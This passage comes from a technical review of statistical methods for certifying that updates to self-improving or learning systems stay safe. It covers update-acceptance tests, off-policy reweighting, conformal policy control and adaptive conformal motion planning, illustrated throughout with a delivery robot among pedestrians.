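where $W_1$ is the distance between the two versions' score distributions, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly an update shifts the conditions. With a gain of at least 0.03 and a distance of 0.05, the corrected gain is 0.01 if $\varepsilon = 0.4$ but −0.02 if $\varepsilon = 1$. The decision may therefore depend on a number that the makers would have to know before deploying the candidate.

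SEA combines this correction with an SGM-style error budget and a check for trends in the incumbent's performance. Each part has published theory behind it, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved the combination safe. The agent's proposals may exploit any leeway in the tests, and the trend check comes from work on changes that the agent does not cause. The reported experiments don't establish that the combination is safe either. SEA solved four or five more of 52 software problems with two strong language models, but Sengupta left the update test out of those runs because it took too long.

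Sengupta found that a natural-looking schedule for dividing the error budget, $\delta/[2k\log^2(k+1)]$, adds up to about 1.69 times the allowed total, and had to rescale it.

### Bounding any error or the proportion of errors

SGM bounds the chance of accepting even one useless update. This becomes restrictive over a long sequence of tests, because each test uses some of the allowed chance of error and later tests need stronger evidence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a method that instead limits the *false evolution rate*, the expected proportion of accepted updates that lose more than a tolerated amount.

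In the experiments, TRUST had a budget of 30% over 30 rounds, so the default share was 1% per round. Before any update has been accepted, that share allows a test at the 1% level. After four acceptances, it allows a test at the 5% level, because one mistake would then be a smaller proportion of all accepted updates. A language model also assigns more of the budget to candidates that look promising. It does so before the validation results arrive, so a bad guess wastes budget but doesn't break the guarantee.

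Gao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with two language models and five runs of each combination. These are the averages:

| Acceptance rule | Gain in score (percentage points) | Accepted updates that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| ZayxShawn's test for each candidate | 22.4 | 1.1% |
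| SGM with a Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% |
| SGM with a Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% |

The two SGM versions made no errors because they accepted almost no updates. One accepted none, and the other accepted three across all its runs. TRUST made far fewer errors than the simple rule, but the final gains were similar. Its clearer advantage was stability, as the largest fall in performance during a run averaged 0.05 percentage points with TRUST and 5 percentage points with the simple rule.

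The 2.78% is a measured result, but the guarantee is much weaker. It allows an expected 30% of accepted updates to lose more than 0.10 in score. Smaller losses don't count as errors, so they can accumulate, as in bio-creep.

A limit on the proportion of bad updates seems reasonable for delivery times, where a good update can make up for a bad one. It works poorly for close passes, because nine safe versions don't make up for a tenth that hits someone. The makers could use TRUST's criterion for speed and SGM's for safety, testing each separately.

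### Reusing the same test data

Fresh crossings are scarce, so the makers will want to reuse the same ones for many tests, but later candidates may adapt to them. If the training process uses the last candidate's errors on those crossings, the next candidate can correct them without doing better with other pedestrians.

TRUST draws its test cases repeatedly from one pool and requires stronger evidence when it reuses a case. Its proof assumes that reuse inflates an unacceptable candidate's average result by no more than a chosen amount, $\beta$. If the true inflation is larger, the guarantee no longer holds, and the test results would not reveal this. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to estimate $\beta$ from data. In one setting, 23% of accepted updates were not improvements with $\beta = 0$, compared with 10% with $\beta = 0.01$ and none with $\beta = 0.03$.

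*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a restriction on feedback. The training process receives only a pass or fail decision for each candidate, not scores or individual results. The test data can then influence later candidates only through the sequence of these decisions, and the number of possible sequences is limited.

If the robot tests one candidate a night and has accepted three by the thirtieth night, the three acceptances could have fallen on the previous 29 nights in 3,654 ways. Each of these sequences of acceptances and rejections fixes the next candidate, whatever the test crossings contain, so an ordinary test is valid for that sequence. The method, called REUSE, divides the error budget among all the sequences. This requires fewer extra wins than the number of sequences might suggest, because each additional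 win in a row halves the chance of a lucky result. With a total budget of 5%, the candidate on the thirtieth night would need about 31 wins and no losses, compared with 15 if the crossings were fresh and the makers divided the budget only among nights.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that repeatedly revised a classifier of forest types, with 200 rounds per run and 2,000 reused test examples. Over 30 runs, picking the highest scorer each round led to 75 false acceptances, about 19% of all the updates it accepted. The worst of the other rules had a false acceptance share of 20.7%. REUSE made no false acceptances and improved the classifier by 7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04 for picking the highest scorer.

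The delivery robot's engineers must not see the scores either, since they could pass on the same information by adjusting the training. The reserved crossings will also go out of date. REUSE protects against overfitting to them, but crossings recorded in summer can't show how a candidate will perform in winter.

### How many runs a test needs

A gate is useful only if good candidates can pass it. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired runs that is enough to detect an average gain of $\mu$ with probability $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ now means the chance of missing a real improvement:

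$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

For the tenth test under the schedule above, $\alpha_{10} = 0.05/110$. Detecting a gain of 0.02 with 90% power then takes

$$\frac{2}{0.02^2}\,(2.774 + 1.517)^2 \approx 92{,}000$$

paired runs. At thirty crossings a day, one robot would need more than eight years, and a fleet of 100 would need a month. The size of the gain matters much more than the number of earlier tests:

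| Gain to detect | First test | Tenth test | Hundredth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 59,000 | 92,000 | 126,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,400 | 3,700 | 5,000 |

These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because the formula allows for the noisiest possible scores. Two successive predictors usually agree. If they differ on only 5% of crossings, a test that counts wins and losses could detect the same gain of 0.02 with roughly 2,600 crossings, by the normal approximation. That is still three months of crossings for one robot, so a nightly test could detect only large improvements. The makers could train for several weeks and then test the accumulated change, which is more likely to be big enough to detect.

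A strict budget can also leave too little evidence for any test to succeed. In Wu and colleagues' simulation with at most 512 observations per test, their e-value test detected a gain of 0.10 in 29% of cases at the 5% level. At the stricter level used for the tenth test, it detected the gain in only 4.6% of cases, and they calculated that no valid test could exceed 14.6%. They also prove that, under a formal limit on the evidence each test can collect, a system with a fixed lifetime budget will almost surely accept only finitely many updates. Starting a new budget would let the system continue but give up the lifetime guarantee.

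### Evidence about rare collisions

A better average score doesn't show that collisions have become rarer. A candidate could predict most pedestrians' behaviour better and still hit one more person in every 10,000 crossings, which would hardly change its average. The makers therefore need a separate limit on the collision rate.

If the true collision rate per crossing is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent crossings without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $n \approx 3/p$, known as the *rule of three*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 crossings without a collision, or 1,000 days at thirty a day. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 47,000. A robot that retrains every night would replace the tested version 999 times over those 1,000 days.

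The makers can reuse some of this evidence by replaying the 30,000 crossings through the candidate and noting where it would have given a different command. In any crossing where it would have acted exactly as the incumbent did, the outcome would have been the same, so only the other crossings add new risk.

Suppose the candidate acts differently in 2% of crossings. To keep the added risk across all crossings below 1 in 10,000, its collision rate in those 2% must be below 1 in 200, which takes about 600 failure-free runs to show instead of 30,000. The makers would have to stage these runs in a closed area, using situations that fairly represent those where the versions differ. The limit for the new version is then 2 in 10,000, because the new uncertainty adds to the old. After ten updates of this kind, it would be 11 in 10,000.

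The saving also depends on the candidate behaving like the incumbent nearly all the time. Retraining usually changes every weight a little, so the commands may differ slightly in almost every crossing. If they do, the replay would carry over almost nothing. The makers could treat very similar commands as equal, but they would need to show that the differences can't cause a collision.

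## Limiting how far a new policy departs from one known to be safe

Replaying old crossings gives evidence about the new policy only where it would have taken the same action as the old one. But if both policies choose their actions at random, with known probabilities, the makers can use every old crossing, weighting each one by how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the same action.

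### Reweighting the safe policy's record

Suppose that when a pedestrian is about to cross its path, the robot chooses once whether to wait, pass behind the person or pass in front. A violation means coming within half a metre of the person while moving. The violation rates here are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Action | Violation rate | Probability under the safe policy | Probability under the new policy | Ratio, new to safe |
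|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Pass behind | 5% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Pass in front | 40% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

The makers can read the probabilities from the two policies, but they don't know the violation rates. They do have a record of 2,000 crossings under the safe policy, with 14 violations while waiting, 25 while passing behind and 40 while passing in front. That is 79 in all, or about 4%. To estimate the new policy's rate, they multiply each violation by the ratio for its action:

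$$\frac{14 \times \frac{0.20}{0.70} + 25 \times 1.2 + 40 \times 10}{2000} = \frac{4 + 30 + 400}{2000} \approx 22\%$$

So the new policy would be far too dangerous, and the makers have found this out without running it. Statisticians call the method *importance weighting*. In general, for a situation $x$, an action $a$ and a loss $\ell$ (here 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise),

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\ell(x,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right]$$

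where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The equation holds if the two policies face the same situations and an action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it.

Although the record contains 2,000 crossings, most of the estimate comes from the 100 in which the robot passed in front, because each of those counts ten times. By a standard approximation, the reweighted record gives an estimate about as precise as 370 crossings made under the new policy would.

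### Why the best-looking candidate is usually worse than it looks

Reweighting gives an unbiased estimate for one candidate chosen in advance, but not for a candidate chosen because its estimate was the lowest. Suppose the makers train twenty candidates, all with a true violation rate of 10%, and their estimates scatter independently around 10% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 6.3% on average, so makers who pick that candidate will probably underestimate its violation rate.

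Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that the same thing happens when an agent estimates the risk of every candidate and deploys the boldest one that still looks safe. The data then influence which policy runs, which in turn determines the next data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) was the first to formalise this dependence, which it calls *feedback covariate shift*, a kind of policy-induced shift in which the agent's choices change but the consequences of any given choice stay the same. The paper's method gives valid prediction sets for a fixed policy, but Prinster and colleagues note that using those sets to select a policy voids the guarantee again.

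Many training methods already keep a new policy close to the old one by penalising the difference between them or limiting the size of each step. Somebody has to tune the strength of the penalty, and it doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate. *ProSh* (2025) adds that the safety bounds of step-limiting methods hold only in a small neighbourhood of the current policy, and that these methods don't formally guarantee that an update is safe. The makers of the delivery robot want to choose a tolerable violation rate and derive the permitted distance between policies from it.

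### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues build on *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction from missed predictions to other bounded losses. The robot's 0.8-metre tube is a special case in which the loss is a miss. Its radius is the smallest that keeps the observed misses, plus one assumed miss for the next crossing, within the 10% limit.

The proof relies on a wider tube never causing more misses. An action such as passing in front of someone has no comparable setting that makes it less dangerous, so conformal policy control instead adjusts how often the robot takes each action. But risk may not rise steadily as the policy departs further from the safe one. For example, if the new policy drops one of the old policy's mistakes but adds a worse one, risk can fall at first and then rise.

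For the delivery robot, the method would work like this:

1. Run the safe policy and record each situation, the action taken, its probability and any violation. Use some of the records for training and reserve the rest for calibration.
2. Train a new policy by any method.
3. Start with a small number $\beta$. Cap the new policy's probability for each action at $\beta$ times the safe policy's, then rescale the results to add up to 1:

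$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\right)$$

4. Give each calibration record a weight $w_i$, the ratio of the clipped policy's probability to the safe policy's. Add an imaginary next crossing with the largest possible weight, $w_{\max}$, and the worst possible loss, $B$. Then check whether

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \;\leq\; \alpha$$

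5. If the check passes, raise $\beta$ slightly and repeat steps 3 and 4. At the first failure, stop and keep the last $\beta$ that passed.

Searching from cautious to bold means every setting up to the chosen one has passed. A search in the other direction might stop at a bold setting that passed by luck, even though more cautious ones would have failed.

With $\beta = 2$, the caps are 1.40 for waiting, 0.50 for passing behind and 0.10 for passing in front. Only the last one has any effect. The clipped values 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 add up to 0.60, so rescaling gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17:

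| Policy | Wait | Pass behind | Pass in front | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4% |
| New | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Clipped at $\beta = 2$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 9.5% |

The clipped policy passes in front 3.3 times as often as the safe one, because rescaling raises every probability. So $\beta$ adjusts how far the new policy departs from the safe one, but does not strictly limit the final ratio between their probabilities.

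If all 2,000 crossings are calibration data, the imaginary crossing raises the measured risk from 9.5% to about 9.7%. With a tolerance of 10%, $\beta = 2$ passes and the search stops at about 2.13. With 200 crossings and the same violation rates, the imaginary crossing would carry much more weight, and $\beta = 2$ would fail because the measured risk would be about 11%.

The robot can use *rejection sampling* to act on the rescaled probabilities without calculating them. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with a probability that depends on the action, and draws again if it rejects it. At $\beta = 2$, the robot always accepts waiting or passing behind, and accepts passing in front one time in five. Overall, it rejects 40% of its draws. Rejection sampling is more useful when an action is a long string of symbols, because adding up the probabilities of all possible strings would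 be impractical.

High-confidence policy improvement would reject the new policy outright, whereas conformal policy control can make some use of it. The makers can also change their tolerance later without retraining.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $L$ be the loss on the next crossing. Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \;\leq\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

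The number $\varepsilon$ measures *stability*. It bounds the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when a different record is left out of the data. If $\alpha$ is 10%, $B$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the expected violation rate is at most 11.8%.

The bound includes the extra term because the makers use the data to choose the policy. If a single unlucky crossing could move $\beta$ from 2 to 5, the choice would depend heavily on chance, and the bound would be weak. Clipping limits the effect of such changes because a 1% change in $\beta$ changes any action's probability by about 1% at most. The makers don't know $\varepsilon$ in advance, but they could estimate it by recalculating $\beta$ with individual records left out, then aim for a stricter $\alpha$ to compensate.

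The guarantee holds on average across situations and possible calibration sets, like the tube's 90% coverage. A robot that met the limit overall could still violate the half-metre rule much more often around children.

### Results so far

Prinster and colleagues tested the clipping method on choosing training data and on designing sequences. In the first test, a model repeatedly chose the next record to learn from while trying to avoid records marked as infeasible. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target on three datasets, and prediction errors still fell, in some cases further than without any control. One dataset describes the joint angles of a robot arm, but the test used only tabular data and did not involve operating a robot. The constraints were also artificial.

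In the harder sequence test, a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols and learned from their scores, which came from a function that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible proposals under control while the scores continued to improve. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 0.6 still allows most proposals to fail, which is acceptable for simulated molecules but not for a robot among people.

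A smaller experiment compared the method with a standard optimiser for problems with unknown constraints. The optimiser's violation rate exceeded the 40% target at all three settings, while the clipped version's rate stayed well below it, with similar or better rewards.

Another experiment used a related method that adjusts a threshold instead of clipping a policy. The method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. For target shares of false claims between 0.5% and 10%, the average share among the claims it kept stayed at or below the target, and it kept at least as many true claims as the existing methods did.

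These tasks show that the calibration works when each choice is separate and a failure does little harm. None of them involves navigation, so they don't test how the calibration would perform when one steering command determines which situation the robot faces next.

### What the delivery robot would need

The method requires a starting policy whose true risk is already within the tolerance. Any existing policy works if its developers accept its violation rate, but they need good reason to believe that rate. A starting policy with a 4% violation rate can't support a 1% target, no matter how long the search runs.

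The makers must also be able to calculate each action's probability. Many planners always choose the action with the best score, so every action has a probability of either 0 or 1 and the ratios are useless. Such a planner would have to choose with some randomness. The clipped policy can also only change how often the robot takes actions that the safe policy already takes at least occasionally. If the safe policy never passes in front of people, for example, the cap for that action is zero at every $\beta$, and the clipped policy will never do so either.

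The weights correct only for the robot's own choices, so the mix of situations and the way people respond to each action must also stay the same. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for changes in either and recalibrating.

Finally, the theorem assumes exact weights, which take too much computation after several updates because they involve every possible ordering of the data. The method instead treats all earlier records as if they came from one mixture of the past policies. It also estimates the largest possible weight from a sample, so it may miss a rare action with a larger weight. For the robot's first update, all the data come from a single safe policy, so the mixture introduces no error. After thirty nights of updates, each chosen using data from the nights before, the mixture is an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

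### Why long routes are harder

So far, each crossing has involved one choice. A real robot might choose a speed and direction ten times a second, which makes 100 choices in a ten-second crossing. The ratio for the whole crossing is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy makes each action only 5% more likely than the safe one does, the whole sequence becomes

$$1.05^{100} \approx 131$$

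times as likely. To keep the ratio for the crossing below 2, the ratio at each step would have to stay below about 1.007.

Conformal policy control handled strings of 32 symbols, but it treated each string as one action, so it could generate a whole string, compare its probabilities under the two policies and discard it before anyone used it. A robot can't undo a crossing it has already made. It could plan all 100 commands in advance and accept or reject the plan, but then it couldn't react to the pedestrian.

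Large ratios also make the estimates unreliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem called the *curse of horizon*. Estimates from a sample can hide this growth. In the survey's simulation, the estimated variance was lower for 64 steps than for 32, even with 100,000 simulated episodes, although the true variance can't fall as steps are added. The episodes with the largest weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample. The robot's makers could also get a steady, reassuring estimate only because their record contains none of the crossings that matter most.

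Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, avoid estimating the new policy's risk from weighted data. They first run the safe policy many times to get an upper bound, $\epsilon_{\text{safe}}$, on its chance of a violation during an episode. They then impose a strict cap $r$ on the ratio at every step. Any path that leads to a violation can become at most $r$ times as likely at each of its $T$ steps, so adding up all such paths gives

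$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \;\leq\; \epsilon_{\text{safe}}\; r^{T}$$

This holds for every policy within the cap at once, so the makers can choose the best performer among them without biasing the result. The method needs no model of how people move, but the way they respond to each action must stay the same.

The method's bounds are extremely cautious. Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard, in episodes of up to 21 steps. About 10,000 runs gave the safe policy a bound of 0.9%. The bound on the new policy reached 100%, which is uninformative, at a ratio of about 1.25. Yet bounds calculated afterwards from 1,000 test episodes stayed at around 2.5% over the same range, and a policy trained under the cap stayed at that level even with a ratio of 100. The formula gives such a high bound because it allows for all the added probability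 going to dangerous paths at every step.

A useful guarantee therefore permitted very little improvement. At a ratio of 1.12, the bound was 10%, and the robot reached its goal in an average of 13.7 steps instead of 14.0.

Even this result depended on keeping episodes short. Cloete and colleagues had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as the simulator's default, and cut the maximum episode from 100 steps to 21 once the safe policy had learned to finish quickly. With 100 steps and the same 0.9% starting bound, a 10% guarantee would have limited the ratio to about 1.024. The delivery robot could also decide less often, perhaps once a second. But a child can run four metres in that time, so a separate controller would have to handle emergency braking between decisions.

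### Ways to avoid multiplying the ratios

If the robot's observations contain everything that affects what happens next, the makers can compare how often each policy reaches a given state at each step, instead of comparing whole sequences. The survey describes estimators that do this and so avoid the long product. Observations are incomplete around pedestrians, though, because their intentions affect what happens next and cameras can't record them.

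*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the rewards from a few observed steps with a learned estimate of all later rewards, then calibrates the result. Using more observed steps reduces reliance on the learned estimate but requires more data per prediction. The method can't yet certify a violation rate for tomorrow's crossings, because it predicts total reward and its coverage guarantee is only asymptotic.

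Anisimov and colleagues criticise SPoRt because its bound becomes useless over long episodes. Their own certified box of weights avoids this problem because it covers every critical state, however long the route is.

Another option is to let the new policy act only some of the time. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) limits how often a learning policy can interrupt a trusted baseline controller. If the baseline can reliably bring the system back towards its goal, the whole run stays within a bounded region with a chosen probability. That region doesn't account for pedestrians, so showing that the robot keeps its distance from them would require a separate argument.

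SPoRt's formula could supply one, because its proof allows a different cap at each step, and the ratio is exactly 1 at any step the safe policy controls. If the new policy made at most ten of the 100 choices in a crossing, each with a ratio of at most 1.05, the multiplier would be $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ instead of 131. With a safe policy that has a 4% violation rate per crossing, the bound would be about 6.5%. The makers would have to work out where those ten choices help most, such as when the robot decides whether to wait at the edge of the square or set off.

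## Planning around uncertain motion predictions as conditions change

The delivery robot's planner has to steer around people whose paths it can only predict, whichever policy decides when the robot sets off. The 0.8-metre tube allows for prediction errors, but weather, school holidays and street markets can make it out of date, even if the robot does not affect how people walk.

### From an error radius to a safe plan

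Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, set out a way to build such margins into a planner. They use *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Each cycle runs like this:

1. Predict where every pedestrian will be at each of the next few steps.
2. Look up the error radius for each step, calibrated beforehand on recorded trajectories.
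3. Find the best commands that keep the robot at least the required distance plus the radius from every predicted position.
4. Carry out the first command and start again.

If the radius is 0.2 metres for predictions half a second ahead and 0.8 metres for predictions two seconds ahead, the robot must plan to stay at least 0.7 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position in half a second and at least 1.3 metres from the predicted position in two seconds. Replanning lets the robot pass closer than its first plan allowed, because the radius for a given moment shrinks as that moment approaches.

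Using a separate radius for each step requires a correction, because each step adds another chance of a miss. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the total allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For a crossing with 20 steps, a 5% total allows 0.25% per step, which widens the radii and raises the minimum number of recorded trajectories from 19 to 399.

The delivery robot's tube avoids this correction because each calibration crossing contributes only one number, the largest error at any moment. However, this makes the tube as wide half a second ahead as several seconds ahead. Dividing each error by a typical error for its time step before taking the largest lets the tube widen for later predictions. If typical errors are 0.1 metres after half a second and 0.6 metres after three seconds, and calibration gives a multiplier of 1.5, the tube widens from 0.15 to 0.9 metres.

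The safety theorem holds when new trajectories come from the same source as the recorded ones, the robot doesn't change how people move, and the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories and a 5% target, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed within every radius.

In a second simulation, a self-driving car at an intersection with four pedestrians broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs. The theorem doesn't fully cover this result, because Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest of several calibrated radii, corrected for 30 steps although each run had 60, and let the planner relax the distance limit when it had no other solution.

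### Giving each place a confidence

In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) calculate how confident the planner can be that a place will be free at a given moment. The confidence is the share of calibration runs whose largest prediction error did not exceed the distance from that place to the nearest predicted obstacle. If a spot will be 1.2 metres from the nearest predicted pedestrian and the largest error was at most 1.2 metres in 95 of 100 calibration runs, the confidence is 95%. The planner can then weigh a quicker route against a safer one, whereas a fixed radius makes every position either acceptable or forbidden. To keep the search manageable, the planner groups consecutive moments when a place is safe enough into a single interval.

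The chance of a violation along a route is at most the sum of the chances allowed at each step. With 95% confidence at each step, the allowed chance is 5%, so the bound for twenty steps is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Limiting the chance to 5% for the whole route would require 99.75% confidence at each step.

Liang and colleagues also built a planner for continuous spaces that allows lower confidence further into the future. It compares new prediction errors with the calibration errors and starts adapting its radii if they differ too much. In an example with three moving obstacles and a horizon of 50 steps, the planner avoided all three, while a version without adaptive radii collided. These were illustrative runs, so they don't give a failure rate.

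### Adjusting the radius after each crossing

*Adaptive conformal inference* doesn't assume that conditions stay the same. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working miss rate, $\alpha_t$, and use it in place of the target $\alpha$ when choosing the radius. After each outcome, they update it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

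Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the tube. A success raises it by 0.005, which narrows the tube. Five crossings at the start of a street festival might go like this, using the 99 calibration errors:

| Crossing | Working miss rate | Place in sorted list | Radius (m) | Pedestrian's error (m) | Result |
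|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | 0.80 | 0.5 | Success |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th | 0.80 | 1.1 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94th | 0.90 | 1.2 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 99th | 1.40 | 1.6 | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | None | Infinite | 0.9 | Success |

The tube widens after each miss, which is too late to protect the pedestrian whose motion was mispredicted. By the fifth crossing, no finite radius is large enough, so the robot has to wait at the edge of the square. While it waits, it can still watch people and score its predictions, and the radius becomes finite again after eight successful ones.

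These infinite radii are what make the guarantee work. An infinite tube can't miss, so the working rate never falls below $-\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ crossings gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma} \leq \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is 3 in this example, so the robot can have at most 33 misses after 300 crossings, however people behave. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound allows 21 extra misses instead of 3. A larger step makes the radius adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

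The bound limits the total number of misses but doesn't rule out a miss at any particular crossing. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage averaged over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, while a fixed rule's coverage strayed far from that target. Even with the adaptive rule, coverage could still have been very low in a single week within those windows.

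Later versions adapt better but don't remove this limitation. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several step sizes side by side and favours those that have worked well recently. Its bound on short-term coverage doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the prediction sets are built, but its coverage theorem still concerns the long-run average.

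Strictly controlling the average miss rate can make individual crossings less reliable. Suppose a tube has exactly a 10% chance of a miss on every crossing. Over 10,000 crossings, the total would typically differ from the expected 1,000 misses by about 30 through chance. A rule that kept the total within three of 1,000 would have to offset this variation by narrowing the tube after a run with few misses and widening it after a run with many.

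Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that an algorithm can keep the error in long-run coverage within a set limit on any data, and still match the error rate of split conformal prediction when conditions are stable, provided the limit shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can do both if the limit shrinks faster than that.

### Adaptive radii on moving robots

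A planner must wait two seconds to learn whether a two-second prediction was right. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) brought adaptive calibration into motion planning by allowing for this delay. The method keeps a separate working miss rate for each number of steps ahead, and updates it with the error of the prediction made that many steps earlier. The errors come from the current run, so the planner needs no earlier calibration data. The safety guarantee holds on average over time, and only if there is an acceptable plan at every step.

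Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two target miss rates. With a 2.5% target, the planner found acceptable plans in 83.8% of runs and avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. With a 5% target, the figures were 80.9% and 100%. The drone wasted less space than with two other methods because it kept much closer to the frisbee. But with one of those methods, a standard Kalman filter, the planner found acceptable plans in about 97% of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of them. Dixit and colleagues attribute their planner's failures to find an acceptable plan to sudden jumps in the radius.

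Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, separate planning from checking to deal with this problem. Their planner treats the radii as penalties, so it can still produce a plan when they leave no free path. A monitor then checks the plan against the full radii before the robot moves. If the plan fails, the monitor tries a set of slower or turning manoeuvres, and if those fail too, the robot brakes. The long-run share of steps in which the robot is too close to someone is at most

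$$\delta + r_T + \text{share with an untracked person} + \text{share with no certified action}$$

where $\delta$ is the target miss rate. If the target is 10%, the tracker misses someone in 2% of steps and no action passes the check in 3%, the bound is 15% plus $r_T$. This last term shrinks so slowly that squaring the number of steps only halves it. The robot can count the steps in which no action passed, but it can't count the people it never detected.

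The method also becomes more cautious in crowds because it combines everyone's prediction errors into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares, and keeps that distance from each person. If nine people are each 0.4 metres from their predicted positions, the score is 1.2 metres. Guo and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot.

A circle around a person's predicted position wastes space if people stray from their predicted positions mainly in one direction. An ellipse that extends 1.2 metres from its centre one way and 0.4 metres the other has a third of the area of a circle with a 1.2-metre radius. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, learn the shape of the ellipse from past errors and adapt its size separately. They ran simulations with 20 people in a 12-metre square, changing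 how the crowd flowed or how fast people walked. Collision rates were 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points lower than with the best earlier methods, and success rates were 5.7 to 7.4 points higher. The ellipses also contained people's actual positions more often than adaptive circles did, with 60% less area. However, the long-run guarantee depends on a radius that can keep growing, and the system limits the radius to one metre.

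The robot can also slow down when its predictions become unreliable. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tests this in a highway simulation by switching to a cautious driving policy when the predicted danger plus its uncertainty is too high. When the simulation allowed speeds well above those used in training, the fast policy lasted an average of 13.3 of a possible 40 seconds. The switching policy lasted 34.9 seconds, though at an average speed of 25.3 metres per second instead of 36. A policy trained to use the uncertainty directly lasted only 20.1 seconds.

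### Correcting for a shift before it causes misses

Makers who know something about a change in conditions can correct the tube's radius before the robot sets off. The tube that contained 98% of adults but only 18% of children on scooters had 90% coverage overall because these children made up one crossing in ten. If they make up half the crossings during the school holidays, coverage falls to 58%.

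The makers could recalibrate with holiday crossings, but collecting 99 takes more than three days. They could instead reweight the old records, counting each child's crossing $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times and each adult's $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ times. The new radius must cover 90% of the total weight, including the weight of the next crossing. Gibbs and Candès point out that reweighting requires that the new mix be known accurately and that outcomes in any given situation follow the same pattern as before. Reweighting also makes the radius depend heavily on about ten recordings of children.

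If the makers know only a limit on the shift, they can enlarge the radius to cover the worst case. Suppose up to 5% of crossings may now be completely different. The robot needs 95% coverage on the old data to guarantee 90% on the new, so the makers use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. If 10% may be different, no finite radius is enough. If the change instead makes every error up to 0.2 metres larger, they can add 0.2 metres to the radius.

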